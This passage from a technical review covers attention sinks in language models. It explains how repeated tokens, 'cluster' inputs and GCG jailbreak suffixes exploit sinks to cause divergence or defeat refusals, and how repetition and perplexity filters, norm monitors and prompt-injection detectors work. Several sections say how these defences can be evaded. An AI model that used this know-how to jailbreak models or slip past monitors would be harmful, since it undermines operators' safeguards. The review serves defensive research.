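To test whether attention sinks contribute to the strange output, Yona and colleagues edited LLaMA-1 so that repeated tokens could no longer activate the sink neuron. In the two examples they print, the unedited model moved from the repeated word to other text, and in one case it repeatedly wrote the same few sentences about the Industrial Revolution. The edit reduced this divergence in both examples. This is causal evidence that the sinks contribute to divergence, but two examples can't show how often they do.

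Yona and colleagues' account of leakage is much weaker. Their main example comes from Pythia-12B, a model with public training data. After reading a short word 50 times, it wrote a passage about 3D printing that resembles a web page in that data. But the passage only paraphrases the page, so it would not have counted as memorised under Nasr and colleagues' standard. A model that has learned how 3D printing works could write such a passage without memorising the page. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how sinks would make a model release training data. Their circuit explains why a model loses track of its task, but not why ChatGPT then recited its training data while most other models did not.

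### Tokens and models that do not fit

Some tokens never became sinks in LLaMA-2, even when the researchers repeated them at length. Three of them, "Another", "bit" and "dust", were among the six used in the ablation test. This appears to conflict with the theorem, which covers every token. If a token becomes a sink when it stands alone, enough copies of it must eventually do so as well. Either these three needed more repeats, perhaps because they give the prefix unusually high scores, or they do not activate the sink neurons even when they come first. Comparing each token's norm when alone with its norm after many repeats would help to decide between these explanations. Yona and colleagues conclude only that other factors must be involved.

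The other limit concerns the first stage of the circuit. The researchers introduce both stages as common to many models, but later concede that the first attention layer's behaviour was unique to LLaMA-2. The second stage is well supported in LLaMA-1, Llama 3 and Mistral, where they found sink neurons and large norms on repeated tokens, but they left open how those models mark their first token. The theorem still applies to those models because they also use RoPE. It implies that when a token is repeated enough times, the last copy will look like a lone token to whatever mechanism they have, but not that this mechanism consists of heads that attend to other tokens.

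Even in LLaMA-2, the ablations tested only the second stage. A direct test of the first stage would force a token in the middle of a text to attend only to itself and check whether it became a sink. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) later ran this test on five models in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*. It produced sinks in all five, though the effect was weaker in Mistral. Their repeated-token inputs had weaker and less consistent effects in Mistral and Pythia.

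## March 2025: The cluster attack, which needs no repetition

The convergence theorem covers copies of a single token, which a filter can catch by counting repeats. Yona and colleagues therefore looked for inputs that exploit the same circuit without repeating anything. They found that the first attention layer of LLaMA-2 handles many tokens in groups, and that different tokens from one group can make each other look like first tokens. They called this kind of input a cluster attack.

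### One attention head for each group of tokens

The researchers already knew that the first attention layer separates first tokens from later ones, so they looked for the heads responsible. For many tokens in LLaMA-2, the output of a single head was enough to classify the token correctly as first or later. The head responsible varied from token to token, so the tokens could be grouped by head.

The paper lists three groups, of about 200, 90 and 12 tokens, which together make up about 1% of LLaMA-2's 32,000-token vocabulary. It doesn't give the share of the vocabulary that a single head can mark. The tokens aren't grouped by meaning. The largest group consists mostly of fragments that begin longer words, and the second largest mostly of whole words on unrelated subjects.

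A token that comes first receives its own value from the attention head, which moves it into the region that normally holds only first tokens. When the same token appears later in ordinary text, it receives mostly other tokens' values, which don't have this effect. But if the earlier tokens belong to the same group, their values push the token in the same direction as its own value would and mark it as first, even though the head still attends to other tokens.

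Suppose the head must move a token at least 5 units in some direction to mark it. Two words from the group have values that contribute 8 and 6 units, and an ordinary word contributes −2. The second word in a text gives 95% of its attention to the word before it and 5% to itself. If the 6-unit word follows the ordinary word, it moves by −1.6 units and stays unmarked. If it follows the 8-unit word, it moves by 7.9 units and is marked. The exact split of attention doesn't matter in the second case, because any weighted average of 8 and 6 exceeds 5.

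A post on the forum LessWrong, *the curious case of the bos token*, compares the layer to an employee who has to check whether he is alone in a bar and gets it wrong when everyone there looks like him.

### Measurements on two pairs of tokens

Yona and colleagues tested two inputs, each made of two different tokens from one group, and measured the tokens' norms after the second layer's feed-forward block, which contains the sink neurons. The norms were about 18.4 and 16.5 for the first pair, and 19.0 and 14.3 for the second. According to the paper, these are far above the norms of any other tokens at that point except BoS.

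The second number in each pair is more informative, because the first word of any text should have a large norm in LLaMA-2, but the second normally should not. The second word reached 90% of the first word's norm in one pair and 75% in the other, although the two words in each pair were different.

This reading assumes the inputs had no BoS token in front of them. The paper doesn't say so directly, but it introduces the examples as sinks that arise "even without a BoS token" and prints only one norm per word. If there was a BoS token and the paper left out its norm, both words' norms would be informative and the result would be stronger, since neither word would have been first.

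The sink tokens' norms are in the teens, but they should be in the thousands, because Sun and colleagues found massive activations of that size at this layer and a vector is at least as long as its largest entry. The first word of each pair should be an ordinary first-token sink, yet its norm is also too small. The most likely explanation is therefore that the two teams measured different quantities or used different scales, rather than that the cluster produced an unusually weak sink. The norms are useful for comparing tokens within the experiment, but not for comparing the experiment with other work.

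### How similar the tokens must be

Yona and colleagues prove their theorem only for identical tokens, but a small change extends the one-layer proof to similar ones. The following extension is not in their paper.

Consider the last token of a text, and call its value v. Before it stand k prefix tokens, whose values can be anything and which together receive a weight p of its attention. The other n tokens, including the last one itself, may all be different, but each has a value within a distance ε of v. If the last token stood alone, it would receive exactly v. The residual connection cancels as before, and the attention weights a(j) sum to one, so the difference between the two outputs is

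(sum over the prefix of a(j) · [v(j) − v]) + (sum over the other tokens of a(j) · [v(j) − v])

In the first sum, no difference is longer than 2r, where r is the length of the longest value vector, so the sum is at most 2rp. In the second, no difference is longer than ε and the weights add up to 1 − p, so the sum is at most ε. Replacing p with its upper limit k · exp(δ)/n, as in the original proof, gives

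‖zₙ − z*‖ ≤ 2rk · exp(δ) / n + ε

The first term is the original bound. The second accounts for the extra error from using different tokens, and it is zero when all n tokens are identical. In a layer with several heads, the same argument applies to each head, and the errors add up.

Adding more tokens reduces only the first term, so the bound never falls below ε. If the longest value has length 1, the prefix has 3 tokens, the gap δ is 3 and ε is 0.2, the bound is 0.32 at 1,000 tokens and 0.20 at a million. Whether the bound is small enough depends on how far inside the first-token region the last token would be on its own.

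Without a prefix, k is zero and the first term vanishes, so the input can be short. This fits the published pairs, in which two tokens were enough. But a user's text normally comes after a BoS token, and often after instructions and earlier messages. The prefix term is then the same as for repetition, which took about 1,000 copies to create a sink in LLaMA-2. A cluster attack on a real prompt might therefore have to be about as long as a repetition attack, even though its tokens can vary. The paper doesn't report how many same-group tokens it takes to overcome a prefix.

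The extension also measures how much a repeated two-token phrase, like those Dropbox used against OpenAI's models, differs from a lone token. If both tokens get equal weight, the error is half the distance between their values. For values of length 1, the error is 0.71 if they are at right angles, but only 0.22 if their cosine similarity is 0.9. Some two-token phrases could therefore be much closer to a lone token than others, which might help explain why some of Dropbox's phrases worked.

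In GPT-2, even identical tokens have different values, so ε is not zero for a plain repetition, and the bound gives little reason to expect either attack to work. *The curious case of the bos token* did not observe the grouping in the smallest version of GPT-2 and gave the model's position vectors as the reason, but it had not looked for the grouping specifically.

### Similar values or the same head

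Similar values and a shared head are related explanations, but neither implies the other. In the numerical example, the two words contribute 8 and 6 units in the direction that matters, and their values could differ greatly in every other direction without affecting the result. ε would then be large and the bound useless, but the second word would still cross the boundary. Belonging to the same group is therefore a weaker requirement than having similar values, and it could let an attacker combine tokens that the rest of the network processes very differently.

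The bound doesn't require a single head to mark a token. Yona and colleagues found such a head for many tokens but not all. If several heads mark a token together, the account based on groups doesn't cover it, but the bound still applies as long as the other tokens have similar values in all those heads.

Measuring the value vectors could separate the explanations. If the shared head matters, pairs from one group should produce a large second norm even when their value vectors are very different, whereas if similar values matter, pairs that have them should produce a large second norm even when no single head is responsible. Kiya and colleagues studied mixtures of repeated and different tokens in 2026, but left both the similarity of value vectors and the role of individual heads to future work.

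A third possibility comes from *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), which traces sinks to variance, meaning how widely the entries of a token's vector are spread. Averaging different values tends to reduce this variance, but the first token keeps all of it because it has nothing to average. On this account, two different tokens could create a sink if their values cancel little when averaged. Similar values would often meet this condition, but the magnitude of the average would matter as well as its direction. In the paper's experiments, amplifying the variance of tokens at arbitrary positions created sinks there, so this mechanism does not require repetition. It is unclear whether pairs of tokens from the same group in LLaMA-2 preserve more variance than other pairs.

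### From large norms to a model that loses its task

The two measurements are direct evidence that different tokens can raise each other's norms. They are weaker evidence that the shared head is the reason, because the paper does not report the same measurements for pairs from different groups. Kiya and colleagues later found that in LLaMA-2 and two other models, tokens that followed a randomly chosen different token generally did not become sinks. This suggests that the published pairs are unusual, but the comparison is rough because random pairs differ from them in more ways than their group.

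A sink is defined by the attention it receives, and the paper prints no attention maps for these inputs, so calling the second word a sink is an inference. It is a reasonable one in LLaMA-2, where large norms on BoS and repeated tokens accompany high attention. In a longer attack, however, the same-group tokens would have to share the attention, as repeated copies do, so any single token might not receive much.

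Sinks also form without repetition in ordinary text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* found that full stops and line breaks become sinks because they attend mostly to themselves in several early heads, much like a first token. The new claim in the cluster attack is that ordinary tokens can turn each other into sinks.

The paper offers much less evidence that a cluster attack makes a model stop following its instructions. Yona and colleagues state that non-repeating inputs activate the same neurons as BoS and lead to the same divergence, but all their printed examples of divergent output come from a repeated word. They acknowledge that they did not quantify the attack's success rate, because training-data leakage is hard to assess. That is a good reason not to report a leakage rate, but it doesn't explain the lack of a divergence rate, since one can usually tell from the output whether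 a model has diverged.

The inference is still plausible because preventing repeated tokens from activating the sink neuron in LLaMA-1 reduced divergence, so a different input that activates similar neurons could well cause it. But LLaMA-2-7B regularly treats a full stop as an additional sink without diverging, so one or two extra sinks are evidently not enough. The divergence caused by repetition involved hundreds of copies. To show that clusters have the same effect, someone would have to put a long run of different tokens from the same group in an ordinary prompt and compare the model's answers with those it gives after an equally long run of tokens from different groups. The comparison is necessary because a thousand unrelated words might confuse a small model without creating any sinks.

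No replication of the cluster attack appears to have been published. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) found sink-like statistics at every position in Qwen3-4B and BLOOM, which the original study did not examine, but its inputs were repetitions of one token. Other models may not have comparable groups of tokens, because the groups depend on first-layer behaviour that Yona and colleagues found only in LLaMA-2. A model that marks its first token differently could still fail to distinguish some tokens from each other, but an attacker would have to find out which ones, and there would be no particular reason to expect a string made for LLaMA-2 to work.

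## Filters, monitors and a patch for models already trained

The operator of a trained model can check its input and output text, monitor its internal states, or edit the computation that creates sinks. Redesigning attention could remove the sinks altogether, but generally requires retraining the model.

### Repetition filters

A repetition filter counts how often a token or phrase occurs in a text and rejects the text if the count is too high. It takes little compute and needs no access to the model. But it checks only the text, and the weakness lies in the model's internal states, where tokens after the first can activate the sink neurons. Repetition causes this, but so can other inputs, such as the non-repeating ones in the cluster attack. Yona and colleagues therefore regard a repetition filter as only a surface-level defence.

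A stricter limit on repeated tokens would not help much. The largest group of interchangeable tokens in LLaMA-2 has about 200 members, so a run of 1,000 tokens drawn evenly from it would contain each one only five times. Ordinary English of that length contains "the" dozens of times, so a filter strict enough to reject the run by counting single tokens would also reject almost any English text. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a run, so it may not disturb the model.

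The filter also rejects harmless repetition, such as that in server logs, columns of zeros and song choruses. Even a long run of one token may create no sinks, since some tokens never became sinks in LLaMA-2. The right limit also depends on the model. Llama 3 needs far more repeats than LLaMA-1 before sinks form, so a limit low enough to protect LLaMA-1 would block many texts that create no sinks in Llama 3.

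A filter on prompts would also miss the 2023 attack on ChatGPT, in which the user only asked for the repetition and the model produced it. An operator could discourage such repetition with a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to choose tokens it has already used. But useful answers repeat words too. In *FragToken*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that an unmodified model's average accuracy on three benchmarks was 54.89% with a strong penalty of 1.4, compared with about 82% at the default settings.

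### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model would be unlikely to produce. Strings found by automated search often look random, so their perplexity is high. A long repetition has low perplexity, because each copy is easy to predict from the ones before it. A perplexity filter would therefore let through the repeated text that a repetition filter is meant to stop.

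Wang and colleagues study attacks that make a model more expensive to run, usually by lengthening its answers. They tested several detectors on 50 query-response pairs for each attack. The table shows how often the repetition and perplexity checks flagged a pair.

| What the attacker did | Repetition check | Perplexity check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary queries) | 4% | 4% |
| Poisoned the model so that a trigger phrase makes it repeat itself (P-DoS-R) | 100% | 8% |
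| Added a string found by gradient-based search (GCG) | 6% | 92% |
| Added a string found by another optimisation method (Engorgio) | 2% | 100% |
| Made small changes to the query (EffiChecker) | 28% | 56% |
| Added a string meant to cause repetitive answers (LoopLLM) | 42% | 24% |

The two checks examined different texts, although they seem to complement each other. The perplexity check measured the query and flagged values above about 174. The repetition check measured how much of the response consisted of repeated sequences of three items, and flagged values above 0.35. The 100% result came from a poisoned model that, in the printed example, repeated the letter A until it reached its output limit. This shows that the check can recognise a response that has already gone wrong, but not that a filter would stop a repetitive prompt. Likewise, the 6% result for GCG means that few of the responses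 were repetitive, and does not measure repetition in the GCG strings themselves.

The 4% for ordinary queries is not a useful estimate of false positives either. Wang and colleagues set both thresholds at or above the 95th percentile for ordinary pairs, which guaranteed a rate of about 5% or less. The figure doesn't show how the repetition check would treat logs or lyrics. False positives also add up when an operator combines filters. Together, the study's five detectors flagged 22% of the ordinary pairs, although none flagged more than 6% alone.

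Wang and colleagues did not test any of the detectors on cluster inputs. A string of unrelated word fragments would probably have high perplexity, so a perplexity filter might well reject it if it came alone. But the filter averages over the whole text, so an attacker could hide the string in ordinary prose. If the string has a perplexity of 10,000 and the prose 10, the whole text stays below 174 as long as the string makes up less than about 41% of it, because perplexity is the exponential of an average of logarithms. Checking each passage separately would make the string harder to hide, but would also flag more harmless passages, such as lists of names or product codes.

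### Monitoring norms and sink neurons

A monitor inside the model could test for the harmful state directly. In LLaMA-2, it would measure either the norm of each token's hidden state after the second layer or the activity of the two sink neurons there, and raise an alarm if any token after the first had a high value. It would cover both repetition and the cluster attack, since both work through these neurons. It could also run on generated tokens, to cover requests to repeat a word forever. It would need little extra computation, because the model already calculates the neurons' activity. Yona and colleagues measured both signals but did not build a monitor, so its detection and false-alarm rates are unknown.

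The main difficulty is that ordinary text also has sinks after the first token. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or line break is a sink, so an alarm for any sink after the first token would go off on almost every document. The number of sinks is a better signal. Judging by Sun and colleagues' counts of massive activations, LLaMA2-7B has about two sink tokens per text, whereas a long repetition can produce hundreds. A monitor could therefore flag only texts with more than a few sinks. The threshold would have to be higher for Mixtral, where common words such as "and" can also be sinks.

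The operator would also have to decide how large a norm counts as a sink. Repeated tokens and the later words of a cluster input can have norms well below the first token's. A threshold close to the first token's norm would miss them, but a much lower one might flag harmless text. The threshold and the neurons also differ from model to model. Monitoring requires access to the hidden states, so a company that uses a closed model through an API would have to rely on the provider.

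A detector with access to a model's internal states can still miss new attacks. Wang and colleagues also tested two detectors that use the model's activations during the first eight tokens of the response. One measures how similar the activations are to each other, and the other passes features of them to a small neural network. Both flagged every response from the poisoned model, but only 0% and 6% of the responses to GCG strings, no more than the 6% they flagged for ordinary queries. The neural network's perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears, because Wang and colleagues had trained it on responses to the same 50 queries, including those from the poisoned model.

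### Attention-based detectors of prompt injection

Other monitors, developed to detect prompt injection, measure where the model's attention goes. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in data the model processes, such as an e-mail. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko et al., 2024) found that in certain heads an injected instruction draws the last input token's attention away from the original instruction. Its detector averages the attention that these heads give to the original instruction and rejects the input if this "focus score" is too low. The detector uses attention weights that the model computes anyway, so it doesn't have to run the model again.

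Hung and colleagues chose the heads using 30 random sentences, with and without a simple injected instruction. They kept a head only if its mean score on the normal sentences, minus four standard deviations, was above its mean score on the attacked sentences plus four standard deviations. This left roughly three of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, or about 0.3%.

Attention Tracker achieved an AUROC between 0.97 and 1.00 on two datasets and five models. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On one of the datasets, using only the selected heads instead of all of them raised the AUROC for Llama-3-8B from 0.821 to 0.986.

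The natural sink on the first token complicates such a score. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to BoS, 15% to the instruction and 5% to the data. On another input, it gives 40% to BoS, 45% to the instruction and 15% to the data. The instruction gets three times as much attention as the data in both cases, but its raw share rises from 15% to 45% because the sink is weaker. The formula in Hung and colleagues' paper uses this raw share. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out that the published code uses another formula:

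focus score = attention to instruction / (attention to instruction + attention to data)

This gives 0.75 for both inputs, so the strength of the BoS sink no longer matters.

Kawasaki and Lee also tested the method on AI agents, which read long tool outputs such as bank records and chat messages. They reproduced the strong results on short prompts, with an average AUROC of 0.97 over five models. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the average was only 0.57. Hung and colleagues had found that longer data lowered the focus score only slightly, but in Llama-3-8B the scores of harmless and attacked AgentDojo inputs largely overlapped.

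Length may not be the only reason. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of the heads gave the instruction a larger share of attention when an AgentDojo input contained an attack. Attention Tracker discards such heads because it selects only those whose focus drops. Kawasaki and Lee's alternative, AttnDA, uses all the heads and gives more weight to those that separate attacks from harmless inputs more clearly, whether their focus rises or falls. It reached 0.94 on AgentDojo when they trained it on examples from that benchmark, but only 0.62 when they trained it on Hung and colleagues' synthetic sentences. An operator would therefore need training examples from the agent's own setting. The AgentDojo figures are imprecise because GPU memory limited the test to 51 samples.

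Measuring attention can also take a lot of memory. At 2,048 input tokens, storing the full attention maps raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes. Both detectors need only the last token's attention, so a better implementation could avoid much of this increase.

A detector that rejects every injection also rejects those that the model would have ignored. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce these unnecessary refusals. It uses almost the same ratio as Attention Tracker's code and leaves out BoS and the markers that separate the parts of a chat. One classifier predicts from the ratios in all heads whether the input contains an injection, and another predicts whether the model will follow it. BASIS rejects the input only if both predictions are above their thresholds. It needs labelled training examples and access to the attention weights while the model reads the prompt.

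Both BASIS and Attention Tracker detected injections with an average AUROC of 1.000 on all six models that Qin and colleagues tested. They differed in how often they rejected inputs the model could have handled. When Qwen3-8B classified the sentiment of a text, existing detectors rejected between 86% and 100% of the attacks it would have resisted. BASIS rejected at most 12.4% of them and let through successful attacks in at most 3.8% of all cases. It did less well on other tasks, and in translation it rejected an average of 30.7% of the attacks the models would have resisted.

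The perfect detection scores come from four tasks in which the model processes a single text, so they do not contradict the poor results on AgentDojo. BASIS was also less reliable against an attacker who knew its scores. In one test, Qin and colleagues used GCG to find strings that would hijack the model and also make the second classifier predict that the model would resist. The share of attacks that succeeded despite BASIS rose from 0.6% to 24%.

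Neither Attention Tracker nor BASIS has a published test on sink-inducing inputs. If a web page contained such an input, its tokens could draw attention to the data, and the detectors might flag the page even though it contained no instruction. But natural sinks in the data, such as a full stop, affect the ratio in the same way, so the detectors would have to distinguish them from induced sinks. If a user typed the repeated words as part of the instruction, the extra attention would count towards the instruction and make the input look safer. Some defences against adversarial suffixes suppress the attention a suffix receives, but Attention Tracker and BASIS only measure attention and then accept or reject the input.

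### The sink-neuron patch

Yona and colleagues propose a patch that stops later tokens from becoming sinks while leaving the first token's sink in place. The model depends on that sink, and switching off the sink neuron everywhere, though simpler, would remove it.

The patch takes its replacement value from the second token. In a normal prompt, this token follows BoS, so the first layer does not mark it as first. The sink neuron's value at that position is therefore an example of its value when no sink forms. The patch works in two phases:

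1. While the model reads the prompt, the patch saves the neuron's value at the second position and copies it to every later position. The first position keeps its own value.
2. While the model writes its answer, the patch gives the neuron the saved value for each new token, so the model's own output cannot create further sinks through this neuron.

In the printed code, this value is one of two matches that the neuron multiplies together, so if it is close to zero, the product is small however large the other match is. The code edits only one of the two sink neurons in LLaMA-2, and the paper doesn't report how much the other neuron contributes on its own.

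Yona and colleagues tested the patched models on five standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | LLaMA-1-7B | LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

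Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible, which is fair for LLaMA-2. But all five Mistral scores fell, by an average of 0.68 points, which suggests a small but real loss in performance. The paper gives no margins of error, so the larger drop for LLaMA-1 on TruthfulQA could be noise. The patch should also suppress natural sinks on later full stops and line breaks if the same neuron creates them. The small changes suggest that the models don't need those sinks to answer benchmark questions, but they may still need them in long documents.

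There is less evidence that the patch works than that it has few drawbacks. The only printed outputs are the two LLaMA-1 examples mentioned earlier, in which the patch reduced divergence. Even there, when the repeated word was "poem", the patched model appears to have drifted to related words such as "poetry" and "rhyming", which it then repeated. Yona and colleagues state that the patch also mitigates the cluster attack, but they report no test of this. The claim is plausible because the patch overrides the neuron regardless of the input.

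Yona and colleagues acknowledge that the patch also leaves part of the underlying problem unsolved. It prevents repeated tokens from becoming sinks, but the first attention layer still produces almost the same state for the thousandth and thousand-and-first copies of a word. A patched model could therefore still miscount how often the word appears in its input or output.

### If the second token is already marked

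The patch assumes that the second token is not a sink. Yona and colleagues do not test what happens when it is, so the following is an inference from their code. If the first layer marks the second token as first, the sink neuron has a high value there. The patch then copies that value to the rest of the prompt, which could help create the sinks it was meant to prevent.

This could happen if an operator ran LLaMA-2 without a BoS token. If a prompt then began with two copies of the same token, the first layer would mark both. A cluster input could do the same with two different words. With BoS in front, the second token would normally stay unmarked. In many chat services, the provider's own text also occupies that position, so a user couldn't choose the token there.

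Even without BoS, the later tokens might not all become full sinks. The code copies only one of the two matches, so an ordinary token whose other match is close to zero would still receive little from the neuron. Repeated tokens can have high values for both matches, so they would be more likely to become sinks, and the patch would then fail on the inputs it was designed for. An operator could avoid this by measuring the neuron's typical value on ordinary text in advance and using it for every prompt, so that an attacker could not influence it.

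## 2025 and 2026: Suffixes and images that create sinks

Repetitions and cluster inputs exploit a known circuit, and a person could write them by hand. Automated search finds other inputs that draw attention. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually found by optimisation, that an attacker adds to a request to make a chat model answer what it would otherwise refuse. The best-known search method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. GCG selects strings for making the model comply, not for their effect on attention, but the strings it finds tend to draw a great deal of attention.

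### The path from the suffix to the answer

A chat service puts every message into a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the message to end the user's turn and open the model's. The suffix is between the request and these template tokens. Because of the causal mask, the request tokens can't attend to the suffix, so their hidden states are the same with or without it. If those states indicate that the request is harmful, the suffix can't change that. It can affect the answer only if the template tokens attend to it and carry its influence forward, or if the answer tokens attend to it directly.

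*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) tests these routes with attention knockout, which stops chosen tokens from attending to chosen others. The attack depends on the template tokens, the last few tokens before the answer begins. It failed when these tokens could not attend to the suffix, even though the answer still could attend to it directly.

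Removing a token from the softmax also redistributes its weight to the other tokens, so the knockout doesn't show why the template tokens matter. For example, if the last template token gives 50% of its attention to BoS, 10% to the request, 30% to the suffix and 10% to the template, removing the suffix raises these shares to about 71% for BoS and 14% each for the request and the template. The attack could then fail because the suffix's content is missing or because the request has more influence. Setting the suffix's value vectors to zero while keeping the attention weights unchanged would separate these explanations. If the attack still worked, the suffix would only need to absorb attention, as an ordinary sink does.

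### Hijacking and universality

Attention weights alone don't show how much a suffix changes a template token, because the values matter too. If o is the attention output for a template token and c is the part of it that comes from the suffix's weighted values, one way to express the suffix's share is

share = (c · o) / (o · o)

The shares of all parts of the prompt add up to one. A part whose contribution is at right angles to the total has a share of zero, however much attention it gets.

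Ben-Tov and colleagues used a dominance score to measure how much the suffix determines the template tokens' representations. GCG suffixes dominated these representations to an unusual degree, which the researchers call hijacking. The name fits the attention step, but the takeover can't be complete, because a jailbreak is useful to an attacker only if the model answers the harmful request. Information about the request must still reach the answer, and it can do so directly because each answer token can attend to the request.

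Hijacking also helps to explain why some suffixes are more universal than others, meaning that they work on more of the harmful requests that played no part in the search. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the more universal suffixes were also the stronger hijackers. A plausible reason is that a suffix that dominates the template tokens depends less on the request it follows. The correlation could have another cause, such as a more thorough search that improves both. But the researchers found better evidence that hijacking contributes to universality when they changed the search to favour hijacking. Universality rose by up to five times in some cases, and the change needed no extra computation.

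They then tried to suppress the mechanism in three small or medium-sized chat models, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. Attack success fell from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model, and performance on ordinary tasks fell by 0.6 to 2.2 points. The 60% reflects the mix of attacks that the researchers chose for the test, so the relative reduction is more informative. The preprint's text gives this reduction as 2.5 to 10 times, but its table supports only 2.5 to 6.4 times. The abstract of the version in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* claims only that suppression at least halves the attack's success.

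Suppression has an advantage over the prompt-injection detectors described earlier because it weakens the attack without rejecting the prompt. But its loss of 2.2 points is larger than any that Yona and colleagues reported for the sink-neuron patch, although the two teams used different models and tests. An attacker who knew about the defence might also search for suffixes that succeed with less dominance, much as Qin and colleagues searched for strings that could get past BASIS.

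### The refusal direction

Hijacking describes how the suffix gains influence, but not why that influence stops the model from refusing. One explanation involves the refusal direction, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues described in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They averaged a chat model's hidden states over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages:

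r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The refusal direction is the direction of r at a suitable layer and token position. The further a hidden state lies along it, the more likely the model is to refuse. The researchers showed that the relation is causal in 13 open chat models. Removing the direction made the models stop refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. They also found that one adversarial suffix in a small Qwen model reduced the hidden state's component along the refusal direction. The heads that normally contributed to that component shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

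*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (ICML 2026) reports that tokens in adversarial suffixes are prone to becoming sinks, meaning that later tokens give them disproportionate attention. Amplifying the influence of these sinks raised the attack's success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut success by up to 84%. The effect appeared across several models and kinds of suffix attack.

These are relative changes, and the largest ones observed. An increase of 276% multiplies the success rate by 3.76, so the original attack can't have worked more than about 27% of the time, or the result would exceed 100%. It could have gone from 5% to 19%, for example. A suffix that already worked on most requests would have little room to improve. The 84% reduction would take a success rate of 50% down to 8%. It is about the same as the 6.4-fold reduction that Ben-Tov and colleagues' suppression achieved at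 best, though the match may be a coincidence.

Weakening the suffix sinks made the attack less successful and amplifying them made it more successful, so the sinks are unlikely to be just a by-product of a successful attack. Weakening alone would be ambiguous, since almost any damage to an optimised suffix might stop it from working, but random damage would be unlikely to improve it. Amplification is a laboratory intervention, however, because it requires access to the model's internals, and someone with that access could bypass refusal in simpler ways.

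The paper traces the effect to small changes along the refusal direction that add up from layer to layer. These changes must point opposite to the refusal direction, because they reduce the hidden state's alignment with it, although the abstract's description of them as "aligned with the refusal direction" could suggest that they cause refusals.

Small changes can accumulate because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose a request normally brings the last template token to 8 units along the refusal direction, and the model refuses above 5. If the suffix sinks subtract 0.2 units in each of 20 layers, the total falls to 4 and the model complies. A monitor that checks each layer separately would measure a change of only 0.2 units. The example ignores how later layers respond to earlier changes, which could strengthen or weaken the effect.

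### Whether a dominant suffix is a sink

A token can receive a lot of attention and contribute little, as BoS does in many heads. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that, in several models, the value vector at the sink position was typically 5% to 30% as long as an ordinary one in the same head. The following example uses 10% and invented attention weights.

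| Part of the prompt | Attention weight | Value length | Size of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoS | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Suffix | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Request | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.15 |

The suffix receives less than half as much attention as BoS but dominates the output, contributing about four times as much. If its value vectors were as short as those of BoS, it would contribute only 0.025 and could harm the model only by taking attention away from the request.

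The results suggest that the suffix tokens contribute content as well as absorbing attention. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the suffix shapes the template tokens' representations, and *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* found that the suffix sinks push hidden states away from refusal. An idle sink, which only absorbs attention, could in principle also get past a refusal. If it reduced the request's influence on the template tokens far enough, too little of the refusal signal might reach them.

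They would still count as sinks if the word means only a token that receives a lot of attention. They resemble the broadcasting sinks that Fesser and colleagues found in image models, but they spread a harmful update instead of a useful summary of the input. The older idea of a sink as a token that absorbs unused attention describes them poorly.

Sinks created by a suffix may form differently from the sink on the first token. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes sinks that arise in the middle layers as the main sink weakens, when certain feed-forward blocks turn a token's representation towards that of the main sink. These secondary sinks receive less attention than the main sink, and how many layers they last depends on the norm of the vector that the block produces. A suffix could exploit this process without resembling a first token in the early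 layers. Measuring the suffix tokens' norms layer by layer would show whether it does. If the norms rose in the second layer of LLaMA-2, the suffix would share a mechanism with repetition and the cluster attack, and the sink-neuron patch might help against it. If they rose only later, the patch would probably do little.

The answer also depends on whether one measures single tokens or the whole suffix. Twenty suffix tokens that each receive 3% of a template token's attention receive 60% together, so the suffix can dominate even if none of its tokens is a sink. Gu and colleagues' metric averages the attention a token receives from itself and from later tokens, so the result for a suffix token near the end of a prompt depends heavily on how much text follows. If five template tokens follow it, the average covers only six weights. Once the model's response has grown to 100 tokens, the average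 covers 106, and the same token may no longer qualify as a sink.

A stricter definition in the survey by Su and colleagues counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives is many times the average, for example more than 1,000 times. In a prompt of T tokens, the attention weights each token gives out sum to 1, so the average token receives a total of 1 and no token can receive more than T. Applied to softmax weights, a factor of 1,000 therefore rules out sinks in any prompt shorter than 1,000 tokens. This includes most requests with a suffix, so the claim that suffixes create sinks is only meaningful with a stated threshold.

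### Other evidence on how suffixes work

Some studies of jailbreaks only partly fit the hijacking account. *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) found that the components that matter most when a suffix succeeds attend to the system prompt, the request and the suffix at the same time. The paper takes this as support for the idea from Wei and colleagues (2023) that a jailbreak makes the model's training to follow instructions compete with its safety training. On that view, the suffix changes the balance between the two influences without eliminating either.

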